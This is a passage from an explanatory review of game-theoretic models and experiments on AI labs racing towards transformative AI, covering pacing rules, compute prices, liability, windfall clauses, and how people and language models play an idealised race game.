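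The common rule is a form of pacing, though at first it looks almost like a halt to training. Progress continues because Gan assumes that data centre construction continues and that computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do. After 69 months there is almost 3,000 times as much computing power, and 0.06% of it is more than three times what a racing lab used for capability research at the start. The rule would therefore not restrict data centre construction, and the timetable would be much longer if construction stopped too.

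The model's inputs are assumptions. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers them "for the sake of example". Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then picks the value of *k* that makes them choose that share. The model therefore calculates how strong the contest for the prize would have to be if real labs were racing this hard, and its result is not evidence that they are. Discounting and the shared danger account for only 0.75 of the required 8.25 points, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest.

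The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. A racing lab goes too fast because it wants the prize and because it ignores two thirds of the danger it creates. If speed stops affecting the prize, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab first counts all the danger from its own research, the chance falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The two causes multiply each other because a lab that counts a third of the danger acts as if every reward for speed were three times as large. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

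The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest's average share falls to 44%. If it is below about 12%, labs would spend more than half their computing power on capability research even if speed didn't improve their chance of winning the prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers find median risks of 5% to 10%, although those figures aren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff and so should be lower than the model's. A lab that believed them might well race even if it feared no rival. At a 10% risk, one more month is worth 0.63% when labs spend half their computing power on capability research. This is less than the 0.75% a lab would require without a contest, but more than the 0.25% the labs would require together, so they would still gain from a common rule.

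All of this depends on safety researchers making good use of the time. In the main scenario, a year of their work cuts the danger of every later model by almost two thirds. If they learned nothing, *V* would be negative at any speed, and a common rule would not slow anybody down.

The labs in the model also have to choose one research share and keep it throughout. AI Futures Project objects to this kind of slowdown because it adds most of the extra time early, when models are less capable, and the forecasters would rather have it late. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger at full speed falls in roughly the last three months. A rule that slowed only those months might achieve as much safety with less delay.

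Gan's common rule is the best one for the labs, not for everyone else. The calculation leaves out the labs' income from customers during the takeoff, the benefits of AI to the public, and the harm a catastrophe would do to people who own no share in a lab.

### Two, three or four labs

A lab with more rivals takes into account a smaller share of the danger and can win the prize from more competitors. As the number of labs changes, Gan holds constant both each lab's computing power and the industry's total danger at any given speed.

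| Labs | *V* required for a month of delay | Spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% + 4.5% = 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.0% + 9.6% = 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

With a fourth lab, the industry reaches the upper limit, where labs spend 5% on safety and have nothing left for customers. No real company would do that, because companies need revenue, so the last row is best read as showing the direction of change, not as a forecast.

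An extra lab may also add danger of its own. When Gan assumes that each lab adds a fixed amount of danger, a fourth lab can make the others slightly less eager to race, because each has a smaller chance of winning the prize. Total danger still rises as the number of labs grows from one to five.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion from a different assumption. Their model holds the industry's total resources fixed and divides them among more firms. Each firm then spends a larger fraction of its share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

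They also identify a critical number of firms above which companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains why in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). A catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". That would explain why some executives warn about AI while building it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

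David Sacks said that if an AI company fails, others will take its place, and other companies probably would take over its chips. But in Gan's model, going from three labs to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. The failed lab's chips sit idle in that model. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the survivors inherit everything, and the race still slows down. A failure could therefore slow research even if no data centre closed.

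### The price of computing power

A halt to construction would make computing power scarcer and therefore more expensive. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) study whether higher prices would make competing developers safer. In their model, each developer buys computing power and splits it between performance and safety. Three parameters describe the technology: *α* is how quickly safety improves with the computing power used for it, *β* is how quickly performance improves with the computing power used for it, and *θ* is how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

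When developers are identical, a higher price for computing power makes a disaster less likely only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a developer doubles its spending on both performance and safety. If *θ* is 2, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 29%, so cheap computing power is dangerous. If *θ* is 0.5, the odds rise by 19%, so a higher price would make a disaster more likely. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that there is far less research on how safety scales with computing power than on how performance does, so it is hard to say which side of the threshold real labs are on.

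A government could also lower the price of computing power for a single developer. If the discount is large enough, its rivals can no longer compete, and the favoured developer can spend its cheap computing power on safety. The chance of disaster then approaches zero. A small discount can instead raise the risk, because the developers keep racing with more computing power. Even helping the more cautious developer can make disaster more likely. If that developer is cautious because it fears a disaster more than its rival does, the rival may cut corners to keep up, and Jensen and colleagues find many cases where helping the less cautious one is safer.

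They checked these results by computing equilibria for many combinations of numbers, and did not prove them in general. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that restricting resources can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on the number of firms. In their model, giving each firm more resources reduces that risk when the number of firms is below the critical number and increases it when the number is above. In both models, a limit on computing power reduces danger only under some conditions, even when it slows development.

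### Publishing findings, auditing safety and holding back alone

Apart from a common rule, Gan finds one arrangement that would slow racing labs to the coordinated speed, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All labs would then advance together, so none could gain a lead. Each lab's research would also make every lab's models more dangerous, so a lab could no longer ignore two thirds of the danger. Both reasons for racing would disappear, and the labs would settle where *V* = *r*.

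This seems to contradict the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which two equally capable teams that know they are equal take no precautions. But those teams can still overtake each other by being careless, whereas Gan fixes the amount of safety research and assumes that all labs finish at the same time. The race would return if a lab could turn a shared discovery into a product sooner by skipping tests, or if labs published late or withheld some findings. Foreign rivals could also read whatever the labs published.

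AI Futures Project proposes that labs spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research and publish the results. A lab that used this share for capability research would have to publish that too, so it would pay the full cost of work that benefited its competitors. Regulators therefore wouldn't have to judge which research was really about safety.

Safety requirements without a speed limit do much less in Gan's model. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but does not limit speed. To model the most such audits might achieve, Gan raises every lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power. The labs respond by speeding up, raising capability research from 50% to 75%, because safer models make a month of delay less valuable while the reward for arriving first is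 unchanged.

The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 54%, which would be a large improvement for a measure that does not slow the race. Under a common rule with the same safety spending, the chance would be 4%. The 54% figure again rests on the assumption that labs serve no customers, and the model can't show how well auditors would perform.

A lab that holds back alone also lowers the chance of catastrophe. If it adopts the common rule's 0.06% research share, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance falls from 75% to 57%. This is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Most of the fall from 75% to 57% comes from the lab's own restraint, because the chance would fall to about 61% even if the rivals did not react.

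In exchange, the lab's chance of winning the prize drops from 33% to about 1%. The table below shows each lab's expected payoff under Gan's formula, scaled so that a lab in the three-way race gets 100.

| | Chance of catastrophe | Labs that hold back | Labs that race |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 75% | – | 100 |
| One holds back | 57% | 80 | 210 |
| Two hold back, the third spends 50% on capability research | 40% | 110 | 470 |
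| All three hold back | 6% | 330 | – |

A lab that holds back alone lowers its expected payoff by about a fifth and more than doubles each rival's. If all three labs hold back, each gets more than three times what it would get if all three raced, but any of them could raise its payoff from 330 to 470 by racing while the others hold back. Under these assumptions, the labs face a prisoner's dilemma rather than Deadlock, so a voluntary promise to go at the same speed would not last.

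In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one firm can credibly commit to a slower, safer course, its competitors slow down too, and everyone may end up better off. Gan finds that when one lab takes a small step back, the others may either slow down or speed up. Each has a better chance of winning the prize, and so more to lose in a catastrophe, but they are also in closer competition with one another. With three labs, the other two slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what a lab keeps without it, and speed up if it is worth less. With four labs, the threshold is eight times. With only two, the rival always slows down because it has no third lab to compete with.

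## When rivals slow down without an enforced agreement

In Gan's model, each lab chooses its research share once and keeps it, so no lab can slow down temporarily to see whether the others follow. Real companies can do that, and can speed up again if nobody joins them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh give two profit-seeking firms this freedom and find that the firms would sometimes hold AI to a safe pace without a government making them. In Tan's model, which ends with one irreversible deployment, greater danger doesn't deter anyone.

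### Two firms and a safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm picks a speed at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This risk can increase with the leader's distance above the threshold, but it doesn't depend on the other firm's capability.

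A firm that progresses at full speed raises its own profit at rate *α* and lowers its rival's profit at a smaller rate *β*. If both firms progress at full speed, each firm's profit therefore grows at *α* − *β*.

Under the racing strategy, a firm goes at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, its speed depends on its position. A firm that is behind races until it catches up. A firm that is ahead may race a little further, but then normally waits for its rival to draw level. Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance at speed *g*. If they are already slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up.

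Suppose the discount rate is 10% a year, joint racing adds 5% a year to profits, *g* is 0.5, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. If two firms pace together, their profits grow 2.5% a year without danger, and each firm is worth 1 / (0.10 − 0.025), or 13.3 years of its current profit. If they race, each is worth 1 / (0.10 + hazard − 0.05), which is 16.7 years of profit if the hazard is 1% a year and 11.1 if it is 4%.

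The two strategies are worth the same at a hazard of 2.5%. This is the lower of two cutoffs and equals (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow down. The upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)*α*. Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Between the cutoffs, both are. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium, but always racing is not.

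The upper cutoff depends only on *α* because it concerns a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing. That firm gives up its own growth, but its rival's growth harms it as much as before. If *α* is 10% and *β* is 5%, the upper cutoff is 5%. If *α* is 50% and *β* is 45%, joint growth is still 5% and the firms are still worth 13.3 and 11.1, but the upper cutoff is 25%.

These cutoffs depend heavily on how fast the industry is growing. If joint racing added 40% a year to profits, the hazard would have to reach 20% a year before pacing was worth as much as racing. The discount rate would then have to be above 40%, because the model requires it to exceed joint growth. Faster safety research lowers the cutoffs. With *g* at 0.8 instead of 0.5, those in the original example fall to 1% and 2%, so a hazard of 4% would be well above both. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion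 to the distance above the threshold, a racing equilibrium can survive even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

Firms can also get so far ahead of safety that pausing is no longer worthwhile to them. Models above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause, so a long pause means years of risk with no growth. In the example with a 4% hazard, two evenly matched firms will pause if safety needs up to about 3.2 years to catch up with them. If it needs longer, they race forever.

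### What a lone firm would do

The values of 13.3 and 11.1 show that both firms are better off pacing together than racing together at a hazard of 4%. They do not settle what one firm would do by itself. Suppose each firm had to choose between full speed and speed *g* once and for all, starting level at the threshold. With *α* at 10% and *β* at 5%, the model's profit and hazard formulas give these values, in years of current profit:

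| Hazard per year | Both pace | Both race | Race while the rival paces | Pace while the rival races | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.3 | 16.7 | 28.6 | 9.1 | Deadlock |
| 4% | 13.3 | 11.1 | 15.4 | 7.1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 6% | 13.3 | 9.1 | 11.8 | 6.3 | Coordination game |

At 4%, each firm would race whatever its rival did, although both would prefer that both pace. The game is Deadlock below the lower cutoff, a prisoner's dilemma between the two cutoffs, and a coordination game above the upper one.

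Pacing becomes possible in the middle region because firms can respond to each other. A firm that starts to race gets 15.4 only if its rival keeps pacing. If the rival notices at once and races too, neither gains a lead, and the first firm gets 11.1 instead of the 13.3 it would have got from pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of a permanent race can sustain pacing whenever each firm does at least as well when both pace as when both race.

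The same threat doesn't help a firm whose rival is already committed to racing. In one example, a firm with a small lead slows down until such a rival catches up, then races again. It earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow, compared with 0.3448 if it never slowed down, because the temporary safety is worth less than the lead. So in the middle region, two firms could be stuck in a race that both regret, and neither could end it by slowing down first.

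When the hazard is high enough, a leader would slow down even if its rival never did, because there is no danger while the leader waits at the threshold. Always racing is therefore no longer an equilibrium strategy when the hazard is above the upper cutoff. This argument applies only when one firm is ahead, because if two firms are level and one keeps racing, the other can't reduce the hazard by slowing down.

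### Progress that rivals cannot see

A firm can respond immediately only if it knows what its rival is doing, but companies have internal models that outsiders have not seen. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. Rivals see a model's capability only at deployment, which is also when the model begins to earn profits and create risk.

A firm that secretly races during the lag gains a lead equal to the length of the lag times 1 − *g*. The lead is permanent because the rival races too once it notices, but neither firm can exceed full speed. A longer lag produces a larger lead, so pacing can last in the middle region only if the lag is no longer than some maximum.

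In the example with a 4% hazard, that limit on the lag is about 11 years, which is no obstacle. At a 3% hazard, it is about 2.9 years. The limit also falls sharply if relative position matters more. With *α* at 50% and *β* at 45%, pacing at a 4% hazard survives a lag of at most ten months, even though joint pacing and joint racing are worth the same as before. Hidden progress is therefore most damaging when companies mainly take profits from one another.

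Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. In this version, joint racing is also a Nash equilibrium outcome, no matter how high the hazard or how short the lag. Openness about internal models, for instance through outside evaluators, can make pacing possible but does not ensure that firms choose it. The model also leaves out any danger from systems that a company uses only internally. If those systems are dangerous too, they could cause harm before a rival had anything to respond to.

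Halting the training of stronger models raises a different problem. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and he said he thought so. Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and models two firms that advance at full speed until they stop for good. In this model only development is dangerous, so the risk ends when both firms have stopped.

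If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit. At some capability level, a firm would prefer to stop even if its rival's technology stood still. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes further. But if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the first to stop falls behind while the danger continues, and racing forever can become an equilibrium.

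Endless racing is self-enforcing only if news that a rival has stopped takes a long time to arrive. In one example, the hazard is 100% a year (a 63% chance of disaster within a year), the discount rate is 10%, and a firm's profits rise by 50% a year with its own progress and fall by 25% with its rival's. The news must then take more than 15 years to arrive on average for endless racing to be self-enforcing. If it arrives sooner, every equilibrium ends in a stop.

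This assumes that both firms are known to be rational. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that will never stop. If the firms think there is only about an 8% chance that the other is rational, faster news can do harm:

| Average time before a rival learns of a stop | What can happen |
|---|---|
| More than about 28 months | Both may stop at once, or both may race until disaster |
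| About 7 to 28 months | Both race until disaster |
| Less than about 7 months | A race until disaster is no longer certain, because stopping first can pay |

When news of whether a rival has stopped travels slowly, waiting for proof is long and dangerous, so a firm may as well stop at the agreed time. When news is somewhat faster, each firm prefers to wait for proof, so neither stops. When news is very fast, stopping first is worth the risk because a rational rival will soon follow. Two rational firms could still race until disaster, but the chance of that falls towards zero as trust grows. Stopping first is worthwhile at such a low level of trust only because the danger in this example is so extreme. The result also depends on stops being permanent. A company that could resume training would have much less to fear from stopping first.

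### When greater danger does not deter

Tan begins later in the race, when AGI is ready to deploy and each side expects the other to deploy it. Five quantities matter:

- ***V*** is the value of AGI if it works safely.
- ***π*** is the probability that it does.
- ***D*** is the harm that each side suffers if it does not.
- ***I*** is the cost of deployment.
- ***S*** is the share of *V* that goes to whoever comes second.

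The leader's payoff is (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*. The follower's is *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*. Both include the same expected harm, (1 − *π*)*D*, so it cancels out when a player compares the payoffs to decide whether to lead or follow.

For example, suppose *V* is 30, *π* is 80%, *I* is 10 and the winner takes everything.

| | If *D* = 100 | If *D* = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −6 | −26 |
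| Let the rival deploy | −20 | −40 |
| Gain from deploying first | 14 | 14 |

Deploying has a negative expected payoff in both columns, but that payoff is still 14 higher than the payoff from letting the rival deploy. Tan calls the range of *V* where this happens the "suicide region". A player prefers leading to following once *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*), which is 12.5 here. Deployment has a positive expected payoff only once *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*), which is 37.5 if the harm is 100 and 62.5 if it is 200. The suicide region therefore runs from 12.5 to 37.5 in the first case and to 62.5 in the second.

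Tan says that the region widens as the catastrophe gets worse. In the basic model, the players deploy at 12.5 however bad the catastrophe would be, but a worse catastrophe increases the number of cases in which they deploy and shouldn't. The wider region therefore doesn't mean that fear makes them more reckless.

### Liability and prize-sharing

Since the shared harm cancels out, Tan proposes a penalty that falls only on whoever deploys. A developer would have to post money in advance, through a catastrophe bond or an escrow account, and would lose the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The penalty has to apply before any catastrophe, because afterwards there may be nobody left to collect it.

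When *D* is 100, a planner who cared about both players would count the harm twice and deploy only if *V* exceeded 62.5. Tan calculates that the penalty must be 2*D*, or 200, to make the leader wait that long. Tan concedes that no company or state could put up a deposit worth twice the harm of global ruin. The rule is more useful for disasters that people would survive, and a smaller deposit still helps. In the example with *V* at 30, a penalty of 70 would be enough to make following as good as leading.

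The required deposit may also be smaller than Tan suggests. In the formula, the leader pays only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, which has a 20% chance here, but in Tan's scheme a developer without a certificate loses its deposit whether or not anything goes wrong. A certain loss of 40 deters as much as a 20% chance of losing 200, so the deposit for an uncertified system would need to be only 40.

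Liability also requires someone to hold the money and refuse to return it. A government can do that to companies under its jurisdiction, but the players in Tan's model are sovereign states. Liability between the United States and China would need similar enforcement, and the problem exists because they lack it.

Prize-sharing instead reduces what a player gives up by losing. If the follower got half of *V*, a player would have no reason to pay the cost of going first merely to beat its rival. To match the planner's threshold, the follower's share must be (1 − *π*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*). That share is 40% when the harm is 100 and 44% when it is 200.

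Tan suggests using a windfall clause. *The Windfall Clause* (2019), by O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI firms promise in advance to donate a large part of any profits so big that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. That money would go to humanity broadly, but Tan's formula requires it to go to the loser. Both kinds of payment make winning less attractive, but only a payment to the loser also makes losing more attractive. In the example, the winner would have to donate 80% of the prize to have the same effect as giving 40% to the loser.

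Recent pledges are far smaller. Anthropic said in October 2026 that it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund if its stockholders agreed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026). Earlier pledges by founders and employees bring the total to about a fifth of its stock. Elon Musk responded by promising every child in America SpaceX shares, worth about $11 billion in total, or less than 1% of the company. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI had proposed a "public wealth fund" in an April policy paper. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wants six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to each give the American government a 5% stake. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, put the combined value at about $800 billion.

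The companies present these plans mainly as a response to lost jobs, and they have not settled who will choose the beneficiaries, as Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports. The plans would have little effect on a race. In Tan's example, giving away 5% of the prize raises the value at which a player deploys from 12.5 to 13.2, and giving away 20% raises it to 15.6, still far below 62.5.

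Bova and colleagues add a windfall clause, a pledge to donate winnings, to Armstrong's model. The clause takes effect only if every team signs, so none risks being the only one to give money away. Whether teams sign depends on how much they dislike donating. They would tolerate a more unwelcome donation in a more dangerous race. On a scale where keeping the money scores 0 and a disaster scores 1, two moderately hostile teams would pledge the whole prize if donating it scored no more than about 0.4. With five teams that hate losing as much as disaster, the limit rises to about 0.93.

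Bova and colleagues also find that firms would rarely want to abandon the clause when they learn who is ahead. This is encouraging, but it applies only to firms that are still competing. The clause would be hardest to enforce after one firm has won, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt the courts. Tan's remedy has the same problem. A state that expects AGI to bring it complete military dominance can promise its rival 40% of the benefits, but the rival would have no way to collect them.

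### Why the two models disagree

Tan compares deploying with letting the rival deploy. If neither deploys, both get zero, which in the suicide region is better than either of those outcomes. Suppose a player thinks its rival might hold back indefinitely. With *V* at 30 and *D* at 100, deploying yields −6, and waiting yields −20 if the rival deploys and zero if it doesn't. Waiting is then better if the rival has at least a 70% chance of holding back. If *D* is 200, a 35% chance is enough. So a greater danger does deter deployment once the rival's deployment is uncertain. Tan defends the assumption that the rival will deploy by arguing that the race is already under way. Fudenberg and Koh also start with two firms that are able to race, but in their model each firm's speed can depend on what the other does.

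The models also differ on whether one side's restraint makes anyone safer. Tan uses the same probability of safety whoever deploys, so waiting gives no protection. But Tan also assumes that this probability rises with time spent on safety research, so a rival that deploys later should deploy a safer system. Suppose that waiting raised *π* from 80% to 90%. Letting the rival deploy would then yield −10 instead of −20 when *D* is 100, and −20 instead of −40 when *D* is 200. Deploying now yields −6 and −26 respectively, so waiting is still worse in the first case but better in the second. Because the harm no longer cancels out, a bigger catastrophe favours waiting.

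In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that slows down lowers the hazard while it leads, but not when it is behind, or level with a rival committed to racing. In those two positions, the firm faces the same hazard whether or not it slows down. The hazard therefore doesn't affect its choice, much as in Tan's model, and it keeps racing however high the hazard is. In both models, slowing down alone is useless against a rival that is at least as capable and will not respond.

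The two models differ most in what the follower gets. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, with *α* at 10% and *β* at 5%, a firm with a lead of one year at full speed earns about 16% more than its rival, and the rival can still catch up if the leader waits. In Tan's, the follower gets nothing and has no later chance. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy requires a leader to give up its lead, which a company might do to keep a profitable industry alive. A government that expected the lead to settle who rules the world probably would not, and its rival could not threaten to race later because the race would already be over.

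These assumptions lead to different predictions about how a limited AI disaster that frightened everyone would affect the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher hazard can make outcomes other than racing possible. Tan expects little change unless the disaster leads governments to introduce liability or prize-sharing, and thinks the disaster could even speed up the race if each side trusts its own safety work more than its rival's.

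Their views on monitoring differ in a similar way. Fudenberg and Koh argue that pacing is easier to sustain when developers see a rival's internal progress sooner. Tan agrees that monitoring helps while the laggard is far from being able to deploy, because the leader can then take its time. But a laggard who sees that the leader is about to finish may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with prize-sharing, so that the laggard has something to lose by rushing.

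## How people and language models play race games

Tan expects a developer that is falling behind to rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, tests whether people react this way. The researchers recruited participants online, paired them at random and asked each to represent a company racing against the other's.

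### The experiment

In every round, both players chose at the same moment between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. They could see each other's earlier choices, progress and accumulated risk. A race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which would be the last. Each round paid a few points:

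| Own choice | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Whoever was ahead at the end won another 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. The winner, or both players after a tie, then faced a random draw that could wipe out everything they had earned in the race. A player's chance of losing everything was the share of rounds in which they had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who lost the race did not face the draw and kept the points from the rounds.

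A single round is a game of Deadlock, but the prize and the draw change the race as a whole. If players had to be always safe or always unsafe, they could expect these totals from an average race of nine rounds:

| | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

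The race is still Deadlock at 10%, and it is a coordination game at 60% and 90%. It would be a prisoner's dilemma only between about 13% and 51%, and no group played in that range.

Before collecting any data, Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people facing a 90% maximum risk would play safe more often than people facing 60%, and that people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict how often they played unsafe. But after the first round, participants in both groups chose unsafe 56% of the time, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so.

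Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing how the first participants behaved. This group chose the unsafe option 64% of the time. That difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in a regression that accounts for who the participants were and how each race unfolded. The 10% group also played months later and was 69% South African, compared with 23% for the 60% group, so the lower risk may not explain its behaviour.

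### Copying a rival and falling behind

The other findings are exploratory, meaning Domingos and Han did not commit to these analyses in advance. They come from 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The table gives coefficients from two regressions, with standard errors in brackets. A positive coefficient means unsafe play was more likely.

| Circumstance | Main regression | Preregistered form of regression |
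|---|---|---|
| Rival chose unsafe in the last round | 0.607 (0.192) | 0.282 (0.148) |
| Each step ahead of the rival | −0.296 (0.149) | −0.286 (0.155) |
| Own unsafe choice in the last round | −0.193 (0.192) | −0.620 (0.147) |
| Own unsafe choice in the first round | 0.217 (0.116) | not included |

The first coefficient, 0.607, applies to a player who has just played safe. For that player, a rival's unsafe move multiplies the odds of an unsafe reply by 1.8 (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.7), which would raise a 50% chance of playing unsafe to about 65%. In the preregistered version of the regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the factor is only 1.3, and its confidence interval just includes no effect. Some of the larger estimate may therefore come from pairs in which both players were reckless anyway. People probably do answer unsafe play with unsafe play, but the size of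 the effect is uncertain.

The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. In the main regression, each step behind raises the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, with an interval from almost nothing to 80%, but only if both players chose safe in the last round. If the player has just chosen unsafe and the rival safe, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction. In a simpler regression that assumes position always has the same effect, players who are ahead choose unsafe slightly more often, though the estimate is no larger than its standard error. The effect of position is also hard to isolate because unsafe moves put a player ahead, so the leaders include many people who were playing unsafe all along.

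Participants could see and respond to each other's moves, as Fudenberg and Koh's firms must be able to do for pacing to last. At a 90% maximum risk, two players who always chose safe would earn more than eight times as much as two who always chose unsafe. People still chose unsafe more than half the time, so players can fail to show restraint even when it could be stable. However, the players were strangers who met for one race and could not talk, while the heads of AI companies know one another and can negotiate for years.

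Players in the experiment can also avoid the danger by losing the race, whereas coming second wouldn't protect a company from a shared catastrophe. At the 90% level, a player who opens safe and then copies an always-unsafe rival stays half a step behind, never faces the draw for a setback, and earns 16.6 points on average. Matching the rival from the start earns 6.8. If the winner's setback also wiped out the loser, the 16.6 would fall to 1.7.

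Real companies may have less reason to be careful than these participants, who bore all the risk they created. But they may also have more reason, because the participants stood to lose only a couple of pounds, and someone who would gamble with that might not gamble with a company or with everybody's life. The experiment is better evidence that people react to a rival's behaviour than it is of how much danger an executive would accept.

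### The evolutionary models behind the game

The game is derived from a model that Han, Pereira and colleagues built in *To regulate or not* (2019). The model's virtual players tend to copy strategies that earn more than their own, and occasionally try another at random, rather than calculating a best response. Unsafe developers are *s* times as fast as safe ones but risk a setback that makes them lose everything.

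Suppose the final prize is much larger than the earnings along the way. Two safe rivals split the prize. Two unsafe rivals also split it, but collect it *s* times as fast if no setback occurs. Two safe rivals therefore do better than two unsafe ones when the chance of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/*s*. For safe play to spread, the chance must exceed a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3*s*), because unsafe players win a larger share of the prize. A safe player gets half the prize against another safe player and almost nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe player gets the whole prize against a safe player and half against another unsafe one, which is three times as much in total.

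With *s* at 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, the population drifts into unsafe development even though everyone would be better off if all developed safely, so Han and colleagues conclude that regulation is useful in this range. Below 33%, regulation would hold back innovation that is worth the risk, and above 78%, players become safe without it. They find similar results when racers share the setback. But in this model a safe player who loses the race has hardly anything left to lose, unlike someone facing a catastrophe.

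In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022) let players compete only with their neighbours in a network. Unsafe play became much rarer when a few players had many connections and most had few, but hardly changed when all players had the same number. The handful of frontier labs all compete with one another, so they look more like the second case.

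Domingos and Han interpreted their experiment using four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one opening safe and the other unsafe. Always playing safe is never stable against the others. A rival can play unsafe once, play safe from then on and win by half a step. Even at the 90% level, that one unsafe move exposes the rival to only a 10% risk in a nine-round race.

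This model predicts almost universal unsafe play at 10% and 60%, and almost none at 90%, when its virtual players strongly favour the strategies that earn more. The participants did not play this way. The model comes close to their behaviour only if its players respond weakly to earnings and experiment often, so the fit is little evidence that people used these four strategies.

### Language models in the same race

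Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, a team that includes Domingos and Han, gave the game to language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). They first audited whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow it. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it worked out the current state of a race only 37% of the time, updated that state correctly 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. A model can thus return a valid move without working out who is ahead. The team did not audit the seven models they compared with people, so it is unclear how well those models could follow the game.

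The seven models differed widely. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People also varied far more among themselves. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven typical patterns of play, people's races covered all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's covered only two.

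Claude Opus 5 almost always chose unsafe at the 10% risk level and almost never at 90%, and its average implies that it rarely did so at 60% either. Two players who choose this way get whichever outcome is better, "both safe" or "both unsafe", at every level of risk. But the other player played the same way, so the model did not face a different kind of rival that might exploit it.

Small changes in wording had large effects. Pham and colleagues gave the Qwen model the same game in different stories, with the choices relabelled P and Q. Six of the stories changed its play by up to 34 percentage points when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe. A sentence describing the company's executive as bold instead of cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in every model they tried it on. The models were following a description, so this result is little evidence of what a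 real executive with that temperament would do.

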